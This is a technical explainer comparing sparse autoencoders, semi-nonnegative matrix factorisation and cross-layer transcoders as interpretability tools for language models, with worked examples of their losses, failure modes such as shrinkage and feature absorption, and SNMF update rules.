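# Sparse autoencoders, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation and cross-layer transcoders compared as interpretability tools

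## What a language model holds inside, and where each tool attaches

Sparse autoencoders, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation and cross-layer transcoders are methods for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a neural network rather than only its inputs and outputs. The field exists because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with this gap.

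Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have spread through language-model research since 2023. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) is an older data-analysis technique that Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied to the neurons of language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) came to prominence when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them in *Circuit Tracing* to follow a model's computation from prompt to answer. Most direct comparisons cover only two of the three methods and use small or older models.

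### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which look up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers.

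Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later work uses their description. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

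A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: each of its heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies in a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. So the stream changes at every layer by a simple rule:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

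The order matters slightly, since the MLP takes its input from the stream after attention has already added to it. Applied from the bottom of the stack upwards, the rule makes the stream at any depth equal to the embedding plus everything the blocks below have written. This additivity is what lets researchers ask how much each component contributed. (Each block also rescales its input, a normalisation step that the rule leaves out.)

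The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but no individual number has special standing. If you rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. Someone looking for the concept "French" in the stream has to look for a direction, and can't tell from the architecture which direction it is.

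### Neurons

Inside the MLP block the situation is different. In the notation of Shafran and colleagues, which leaves out constant terms, the block computes

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h) = W_V a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here h is the stream vector that enters the block. For each neuron i, the block takes the dot product of h with row i of the matrix W_K, the neuron's template, and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ. This gives the neuron's activation aᵢ, a single number for each token. The neuron then adds its output direction vᵢ, which is column i of W_V, to the stream in proportion to aᵢ. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers interpreted MLP neurons as detecting text patterns and promoting particular vocabulary items.

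An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons in all, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

Many recent models use a gated version of the block, with activation aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ, where gᵢ and uᵢ are two different projections of the stream. The sum above still holds, but activations can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream along −vᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

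The neuron axes are special because σ acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that carry a given behaviour, in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, though only one matrix multiplication separates the two, so where a tool attaches can matter as much as how it works.

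### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in a language model are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Labelling each neuron with a single concept is therefore not enough to describe what the model represents.

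The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by training very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

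The pentagon's geometry shows how features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, its dot product with either neighbour is 0.31, and with either of the two far directions −0.81. A function that sets every score below a threshold slightly above 0.31 to zero removes this interference. However, if two features that are not neighbours appear together, their sum points along the direction of the absent feature between them. That feature scores 0.62 and the two present features score 0.19 each, so the function keeps the absent feature and removes the other two. Such errors are tolerable only if these features rarely appear together, which is why the hypothesis depends on sparsity.

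The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a large space can hold many more features with little interference than a two-dimensional one can. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the ordering that the hypothesis requires, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Researchers have not settled how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and because the methods that extract readable features can do so where there is no superposition. Extracting features successfully is therefore weak evidence for superposition,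 the theory that motivated these methods.

Neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than their reputation suggests. Using an improved way of scoring each unit's contribution, Arora and colleagues accounted almost completely for subject–verb agreement with only about 200 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons were about as specific to a single concept as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly less so over the full range of activations. There is still a case for learned features, but it is weaker than the field assumed in 2023.

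The three tools depend on superposition to different degrees. SAEs and CLTs usually learn far more features than the stream has dimensions, which makes most sense if the model stores that many. Shafran and colleagues reported SNMF results with 100 to 400 features for layers with thousands of neurons. Using so few features requires only the weaker assumption that neurons work in groups.

### The form that all three share

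Each method rewrites a vector from inside the model as a weighted sum:

activation = amount₁ × direction₁ + amount₂ × direction₂ + … + error

The directions are the features, and the full set of them is the dictionary. The directions stay the same for all text, while the amounts change from token to token. In the superposition hypothesis, "feature" means something the model itself stores, but in the output of these tools it means a candidate the method produces. For each method, it is an open question whether these candidates match what the model stores.

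The last term, the reconstruction error, is whatever the features fail to account for. The original model computes with the whole vector, including the error, so researchers can't discard it as noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports experiments that calculate the error once for a given input and hold it fixed, so that Gemma-2-2B gives the same outputs with SAEs inserted as it does without them. Ameisen and colleagues represent the errors as separate nodes in their graphs. Both methods keep the arithmetic exact but leave the error unexplained.

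A low error is easy to get with enough active features, but a sum of ten thousand terms is no easier to read than the raw vector. Reports on these methods therefore also give L0, the average number of features active per token. Lowering L0 generally raises the error. The SAE experiments on Gemma-2-2B used, at each layer, the available SAE whose L0 was closest to 100, and the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues also have on the order of a hundred active features per token position. L0 suits SNMF poorly, because SNMF enforces sparsity by limiting how many neurons may belong to a feature and requiring the amounts to be zero or positive.

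A decomposition with low error and low L0 can still consist of features that play no part in the model's behaviour, so researchers test features by intervening on them. In *ablation* they remove a feature by setting its amount to zero or to its average over a body of text, then observe what changes. Zero is simpler but can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If the behaviour persists, the feature was not necessary for it, or the model had a substitute. In *steering* they add the feature's direction to the stream while the model generates text. Shafran and colleagues, for example, had models continue the words "I think that" under steering, and tried each direction with both signs because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it.

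Each method outputs a feature as a list of numbers, without a name. In *automatic labelling*, software collects the passages where the feature is most active, and a second language model describes what they have in common. One SNMF feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active on passages about police enacting curfews, schools implementing a framework and someone establishing a code, and it was labelled "implementing / establishing". The procedure takes little enough compute to run on thousands of features. However, as with the neurons described above, a unit can have one clear meaning where it is most active and several others at lower activations, and a label based only on the most active passages will miss those other meanings.

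### Three points of attachment

The methods differ in which vector they put on the left of that equation and in where the amounts come from.

| Tool | Takes in | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | the stream at one point | the same stream vector |
| SNMF | the neuron activations a of one MLP layer, over many tokens | the same activations |
| CLT | the stream at each layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

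Researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream, though they also train them on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. The residual stream is a sum that includes the outputs of all earlier components. An SAE trained on it can therefore detect a concept that any of them contributed, but doesn't show which component it came from.

SNMF attaches one step earlier, before the neurons' contributions merge. Each SNMF feature is a weighted list z of neurons, so we know which neurons it comes from. Multiplying z by the layer's own output matrix W_V gives the direction those neurons together write to the residual stream, f = W_V z. SNMF covers a single MLP layer and leaves out attention and all other layers.

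A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, whereas a cross-layer transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. Because a transcoder feature that activates at layer 5 can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of layer 5 and later layers, researchers can calculate its direct effect on later features and link them into a graph. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention blocks, so the graph shows what information attention moved but not why.

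Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations distinguish decomposing a model's representations, which SAEs do, from decomposing its computations, which transcoder graphs do. SNMF falls somewhere in between, since it describes a pattern of activity in terms of the parts that produce it but does not connect that pattern to other layers.

Each tool could show a different part of how Gemma-2-2B completes the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", an example from Lindsey and colleagues. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An SAE on the stream at a middle layer could show that Texas is represented there. SNMF on an MLP layer could identify a group of neurons that writes Texas into the stream. A graph is needed to show whether Texas led to Austin. In the graph they describe, "Texas" features feed "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths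 also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

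## How sparse autoencoders find features in the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train separately from the language model they want to study. They run the language model over a large body of text and record the residual-stream vector at one layer for every token. The autoencoder then learns to reproduce those vectors using a hidden layer in which each unit is one feature and only a few units may be active for any given vector.

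The features a sparse autoencoder can find depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, at a layer they expected to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for the stream vector at one token. The encoder turns x into a list c with one amount per feature:

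c = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Row i of W_enc is the template that the encoder compares with x, and the bias b_enc shifts each feature's score up or down. The activation function ReLU leaves positive scores as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions:

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … + b_dec

Here dᵢ is column i of the decoder matrix W_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

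loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of all features, and λ sets its weight relative to the error.

A two-dimensional example shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the dictionary consists of three directions of length 1 in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, spaced 120 degrees apart. Like most SAE dictionaries, it is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The three directions sum to zero, so the vector x = 2d₁ also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions reconstruct x exactly, but the first has a lower total loss because its penalty is 2λ rather than 5λ.

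Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and subtracts 0.5, so that cᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ·x − 0.5). For x = 2d₁, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the amounts cᵢ are 1.5, 0 and 0. The encoder has found the right feature, but the reconstruction is 1.5d₁ instead of 2d₁. This systematic underestimate is called *shrinkage*.

More training would not bring c₁ up to 2. When only feature 1 is active, the loss is (2 − c₁)² + λc₁, which is smallest at c₁ = 2 − λ/2, or 1.5 when λ = 1. The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also reduces how active they are.

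Training could also lower the sparsity penalty by halving every feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

### What the variants change

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the error term. In the example, TopK with k = 1 and no bias returns 2, the correct amount. TopK also lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. According to Barez and colleagues, values of k between 32 and 150 are common.

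TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of features, k, however much there is to describe. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance. A later version, BatchTopK, instead fixes the total number of features for a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

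JumpReLU addresses shrinkage in a different way. In a ReLU encoder the bias has to do two things at once, since it affects both whether a feature counts as active and how large its amount is. Say that interference gives feature 1 a score of 0.3 on tokens where it is absent. Without a bias, ReLU lets this false activation through. A bias of −0.5 removes it, but takes 0.5 off every genuine activation as well. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own learned threshold θ:

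JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of θ = 0.5, a score of 0.3 becomes 0 and a score of 2 stays 2. A fixed penalty of λ for each active feature, whatever its amount, also replaces the L1 penalty. In the example, an amount of exactly 2 then minimises the loss if λ is below 4, the squared error from leaving the feature out.

With a fixed penalty, moving the threshold θ slightly doesn't change the loss on most tokens, so the gradient there is zero and can't be used to train θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the *average* loss over many tokens does change smoothly with θ, because a few tokens always have scores close to the threshold. They use only those tokens to adjust θ, raising it if keeping the feature active there reduces the error by less than λ and lowering it otherwise.

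*Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders* compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at three depths in Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. At equal L0 (the average number of features active per token), JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs are an earlier design with separate branches for detecting a feature and measuring its strength. Randomly chosen features from all three designs were about equally easy to interpret.

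Such rankings measure reconstruction, and Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on downstream tasks. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could assign every vector its own feature. Reconstruction and sparsity would then be perfect, but the features would explain nothing.

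Matryoshka SAEs change how the dictionary is organised. Training orders the features and requires the first block of them to rebuild x alone, then a larger block containing the first, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂(first block)‖² + ‖x − x̂(larger block)‖² + … + sparsity term

A small block has too few features to have a separate one for every rare word, so general features tend to form there and specialised ones in the later blocks. The design is meant to address splitting and absorption, two faults described below, and researchers can combine it with any of the activation functions above.

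None of these variants removes an error that comes from the encoder itself. Let x = 2d₁ + 2d₂ in the three-direction example, so two features are present at strength 2. Each lowers the other's dot product from 2 to 1. The ReLU encoder returns 0.5 for both, and TopK with k = 2 and no bias returns 1 for both, which is still half the true amount. Searching for the best amounts for this vector alone would give 2 and 2. Older dictionary-learning methods ran such a search for every input, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not scale to modern language models. The encoder is a fast approximation to that search, and no choice of its weights gets every combination of features right in this dictionary.

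### What the stream gives and what it hides

Because the residual stream sums the outputs of earlier blocks, an SAE trained on it can represent a concept as one feature even if an attention head supplies half of it and an MLP the other half. An SAE trained only on that MLP's output could capture only the MLP's half.

Because the residual stream is a sum, it doesn't show which block contributed each part. Two blocks that each add 1 unit along a direction leave the same stream as one block that adds 2. If an early MLP adds 3 units along a direction and a later head subtracts 3, an SAE placed after both detects neither change.

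Researchers can recover part of this history from the model's own outputs. Before the activation function, a feature's score depends linearly on x, so it splits into one term per block:

score = w·embedding + w·(attention outputs) + w·(MLP outputs) + bias

where w is the feature's row of the encoder. On a given token, these terms give the amount that each earlier block contributed directly. They might show, for instance, that the MLP at layer 7 supplied most of a "Texas" feature. But that MLP is still a single term in the sum. Finding out which of its neurons were responsible, or what in its input set them off, takes a tool that works inside the MLP.

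### The 2023 result and what followed

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the basic L1 design to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They labelled features with GPT-4, then had GPT-3.5 use each label to predict the feature's activity on other passages. They scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

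SAE features scored higher on average than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from principal and independent component analysis, two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer SAE features had little advantage left. Scores also varied widely between features. In one dictionary, the first five features' scores ranged from 0.57, for a feature described as the number 5 and some personal names, down to −0.11.

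Individual features provided more persuasive evidence. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and when Cunningham and colleagues removed it, the main effect was a lower logit for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete "let's". But the dictionaries also lost a good deal of information. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

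The method had mixed success on MLP layers. Many features were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, so there could be fewer usable features than neurons. The earliest layers were an exception. More features stayed active when the encoder and decoder had separate weights instead of the single shared matrix used in the main experiments.

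The next year, Gao and colleagues scaled the approach up to 16 million features for GPT-4. Replacing the stream vector with its reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, measured against the damage from deleting the vector altogether. Deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare GPT-4 with models trained on less compute, and found that with the autoencoder inserted it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

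By 2026 the L1 design served mainly as a baseline, and the large public collections of SAEs used JumpReLU or TopK. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, argue that researchers have often confused several claims that each need their own evidence. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, adding it may make the model write more positively, or the model may use it to judge the text. The review also describes work that looks for planes, curved surfaces or patterns over time, in case single directions don't represent some concepts well.

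It is unclear whether there is a correct dictionary to find. Classical results guarantee that dictionary learning recovers the true directions if they are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate this condition, which fits with the finding that SAEs trained from different random starts learn partly different features. In response, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE while keeping the feature directions perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but the model under study is no longer the original one.

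### Dead, split and absorbed features

A *dead feature* is one that never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. They cite an autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, and in their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% died. An inactive feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error changes it little, and it tends to stay dead.

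The remedy with the best reported numbers combines two steps. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that every feature initially responds to its own direction. They also added a second loss that assigns the dead features a job:

extra loss = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

The term x − x̂ is the error left after reconstruction by the live features, and ê is a reconstruction of that error from a group of dead features. This gives the dead features a gradient that trains them to reduce the remaining error. In the GPT-4 autoencoder, only 7% of features were dead at the end of training.

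In *feature splitting*, a concept that one feature covers in a small dictionary is divided among several features in a larger one. This can be an improvement, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting can also go too far and produce features that detect particular word forms. Cunningham and colleagues found separate apostrophe features for different contexts, such as the "'ll" of "we'll" and the "'t" of "don't". Whether these count as one concept or several depends on what the researcher wants to know.

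There may be no single right level of detail for a dictionary of features. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found that reconstruction error changed smoothly with the number of active features, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. Matryoshka training is a practical workaround because its nested blocks give both coarse and fine descriptions of the same activations within one dictionary.

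*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues described cases where a general feature, such as "starts with S", does not activate on a token like "short", though it should. A specific feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes part of the general feature's direction.

Training favours absorption because using one merged feature is sparser than using two separate ones. Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length 1, with p for "starts with S" and q for everything else about "short", and let the residual stream vector be p + q. Separate features for p and q are both active at 1, giving a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along p + q reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. JumpReLU applies a fixed penalty per active feature, so the totals are 2λ and λ. Under TopK, the merged feature frees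 a place for another feature. Absorption therefore results from training for sparsity, and a better activation function won't prevent it.

This is a serious fault for anyone using features as detectors, because checking the passages where a feature fires won't reveal the ones it misses. Researchers can search for the fault with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. They look for tokens on which the probe responds strongly, the general feature is inactive, and another active feature points partly along the probe's direction.

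Matryoshka training addresses the cause of this problem. Suppose that the first block contains "starts with S" but not "short". That block has to reconstruct p + q alone, and its error is 2 if the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at the right strength. Training therefore pushes the general feature to fire on "short", and the later, specific feature needs to add only q. However, two features in the same block can still merge. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list a design that builds in the hierarchy explicitly, with gates between parent and child features. Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can avoid the problem by using a probe.

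### From features to circuits

Suppose we have SAEs at layers 10 and 11 and want to know whether feature A in the first causes feature B in the second. Adding A's direction to the residual stream has a simple effect on the stream itself. But the MLP between the two SAEs is nonlinear, so A's effect on B depends on what else is in the stream.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron uses ReLU with a bias of −1, and that features A and C each add 0.6 to its score when present. With either feature alone, the score is −0.4 and the neuron outputs 0. With both, it outputs 0.2. A's effect depends on whether C is present, so no fixed number describes how strongly A drives this neuron, and the SAE's weights can't supply the missing connection. Attention also complicates matters, because information can arrive from other tokens.

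Experiments can directly test which earlier features activate a later one. Cunningham and colleagues chose a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing parenthesis, collected 20 contexts in which it was strongly active, and removed each feature of the previous layer in turn to see which removals weakened it. They repeated the procedure on earlier layers to build a small tree of causes. This method becomes slow with tens of thousands of candidate features because each one requires a new run of the model.

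The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues use gradients to narrow the search. The researcher picks a number m that measures the behaviour, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A single backward pass through the model gives the rate at which m changes with each feature's amount, for all features at once. The estimated effect of removing feature i is then

drop in m ≈ cᵢ × (rate of change of m with cᵢ)

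This formula treats the model as linear, so its predictions can be wrong, as the neuron above shows. When A and C are both present, the neuron's activation rises one for one with A's contribution, so the formula predicts that removing A will lower the activation by 0.6. The activation actually falls by only 0.2, because it has then reached zero. Averaging the rate of change at several points between A's full strength and zero corrects this, because the neuron responds over only a third of that range, and a third of 0.6 is 0.2.

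Researchers keep the features with large estimated effects and then test them by ablation. They also keep the SAE's reconstruction errors as nodes in the circuit. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that estimated connections are only candidates. To claim that A acts through B, researchers have to test that dependency.

How they carry out the ablation matters as well. Replacing x with an edited reconstruction deletes the SAE's error along with the feature, and the measured effect mixes the two. The usual correction changes x only by the edited amount:

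x′ = x + (new cᵢ − old cᵢ)dᵢ

Shrinkage also means that removing a feature can leave part of it behind. In the example with x = 2d₁, the ReLU encoder recorded an amount of 1.5. Setting that amount to zero subtracts 1.5d₁ from the stream and leaves 0.5d₁, a quarter of the original.

Circuits of this kind describe particular prompts or sets of prompts. They also depend on matching features between layers, which is awkward when each layer's SAE numbers its features separately. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example, so that a feature has the same number in every layer. Because the stream carries information to later layers, they expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

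Across 10 million tokens, many features were active at several layers, but for any single token a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. The spread over layers was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within one. Features persisted over more layers in larger models. Lawson and colleagues also tried correcting for gradual changes in how layers encode information, using transformations that other researchers had trained for this purpose, and got similar results. A shared dictionary therefore solves the naming problem, but it doesn't give a continuous record of a concept moving through the layers. Reconstruction was also worse on newer models, with about 10% of the variance unexplained for Pythia-70M and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B.

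Researchers can also learn what a feature does without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the fact that the encoder reads from the stream and the decoder gives the direction that a feature writes to it. Comparing a feature's encoder template with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate it. Multiplying its decoder direction by the final output matrix shows which next tokens it promotes. Two further products, with the matrices of the next attention layer, show how the feature changes what a position attends to and how much attention it receives from later positions.

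One feature in Gemma-2-9B promoted variants of "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Only about a quarter of features in the two Gemma-2 models that Liu and Deng studied promoted such a coherent set of tokens. The exact share depends on cut-offs they chose by inspection, but varying the cut-offs did not change the pattern across layers. In Gemma, coherent features were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices to read and predict tokens, features in early layers matched input tokens and those in late layers matched output tokens.

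Liu and Deng tested these readings by removing features on the prompts that activated them most. Removing a coherent feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of similar size. Removing features identified from the weights as important for attention also changed attention far more than removing matched features did. In Gemma, these attention features were more often ones without a coherent set of promoted tokens, so a label based on those tokens would tell us least about many of the features that direct how information moves. We can identify that role from the weights because a feature's contribution to attention scores follows from matrix products. None of the four products passes through the next MLP, where a feature's effect again depends on what else is in the stream.

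## How semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation builds features from neurons

To apply semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), researchers record the activations of one MLP layer's neurons on many tokens and put them in a table. SNMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. The first lists the features, each of which is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. The second gives the amount of each feature in each token.

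### From nonnegative to semi-nonnegative factorisation

The older method is nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF). Take a table A with one column per example and one row per measurement, such as the brightness of one pixel across many photographs. NMF looks for two tables with

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, and each column of Y gives the amounts of the features in one example. All entries must be zero or positive. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two procedures for finding Z and Y, one for squared error and one for a divergence measure from information theory. They showed that neither procedure increases its own error at any step.

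The rule about signs matters because it prevents subtraction. Principal component analysis can describe a face as a large amount of one pattern minus most of another, so neither pattern has to look like anything recognisable. In NMF, no feature can cancel what another adds, which favours features that are present in the image, such as a nose or an eye, but does not guarantee them. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, note that later experiments often produced NMF features that were not sparse, and that NMF recovers parts only under certain conditions.

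Ding and colleagues relaxed the rule in their semi-nonnegative version, where A and Z may contain numbers of either sign and only the amounts in Y must be nonnegative. They motivated this with k-means clustering, which assigns each example to one cluster and describes it by the cluster's average. When k-means is written as ZY, the columns of Z are the averages and each column of Y contains a single 1. Allowing any nonnegative amounts in Y lets an example belong to several clusters to different degrees, and usually gives a closer approximation. In small two-dimensional tests, the resulting features tended to lie well away from the cluster averages, so a feature need not resemble any typical example.

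MLP activations need semi-NMF because many activation functions produce small negative values, and gated layers produce large ones. Adding a constant to make every value positive would allow ordinary NMF, but when Ding and colleagues tried this on a mixed-sign data set, the share of examples sorted into the right class fell from 0.590 to 0.503. Barez and colleagues also warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations.

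Researchers had used this kind of factorisation on transformers before Shafran and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which Yun and co-authors factorised the hidden states of BERT, an early Google language model, into features of either sign, combined in nonnegative amounts. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applied semi-NMF to a model that handles images as well as text, factorising the representations of images for which the model predicted a chosen word. These features are directions in a representation and don't come with a list of neurons. Shafran and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, factorised neuron activations instead.

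### An example with three neurons

Imagine an MLP layer with three neurons and two features:

z₁ = (2, 0, −1)

z₂ = (0, 1, 1)

Each entry is the weight of one neuron. A feature with a negative entry pushes that neuron's activation down. Three tokens contain the features in different amounts:

| Token | Amount of z₁ | Amount of z₂ | Neuron activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, −1) |
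| 2 | 0 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 0) |

In token 3, neuron 3 reads zero although both features involve it, because their contributions of −1 and 1 cancel. Anyone inspecting that neuron alone would conclude that it has nothing to do with the token. SNMF never subtracts a feature, but its features can cancel each other within a neuron, which NMF does not allow. Shafran and colleagues chose SNMF because they expect it to keep the readable parts that NMF produces, but this cancellation weakens their argument.

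The relaxation also allows more sets of features to fit the same activations. For example, we can replace z₂ with z₂ − z₁ = (−2, 1, 2) and change the amounts for the three tokens to (1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 1). The activations stay exactly the same and every amount is still nonnegative, so the definition of SNMF gives no reason to prefer the original pair of features.

Limiting each feature to two neurons rules out the replacement feature, which uses all three. The features z₁ and z₂ use two each, and under this limit they are the only pair that fits the table exactly with nonnegative amounts, apart from changes of scale. Nobody can check this by hand in a real layer, but the example shows that a limit on neurons can narrow down which features fit the data, as well as make features shorter to read.

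### Finding the features and the amounts

In practice only A is available. Shafran and colleagues fill Y with random numbers between 0 and 1 and Z with random numbers from a normal distribution. They then improve each table in turn while holding the other fixed.

With Y fixed, the best Z has an exact formula:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is ordinary least-squares regression, in which the amounts in Y predict each neuron's activations. The small constant λ keeps the matrix inverse stable. In the example, AYᵀ multiplies neuron 1's activations (2, 0, 2) by the amounts of each feature and sums the products, giving 4 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. Neuron 1 isn't part of feature 2, and the 2 arises only because both features occur in token 3. The inverse matrix corrects for such overlaps, and with λ = 0 it turns (4, 2) into the true weights, (2, 0).

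The amounts are harder, because plain regression could make them negative. The update that Ding and colleagues derived multiplies each amount by a correction factor:

Y ← Y × √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and sets the others to zero, while [ ]₋ does the same for the negative entries and drops their minus signs. The outer multiplication, the division and the square root apply to each entry separately. The top of the fraction minus the bottom is Zᵀ(A − ZY), the dot product of each feature with the current error. The factor is therefore above 1 when the error points along the feature, and below 1 when the feature already contributes too much. It is never negative, so the amounts can't become negative.

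For token 3, with the correct features already in Z, the updates reduce to

y₁ ← y₁√((4 + y₂) / 5y₁)

y₂ ← y₂√((1 + y₁) / 2y₂)

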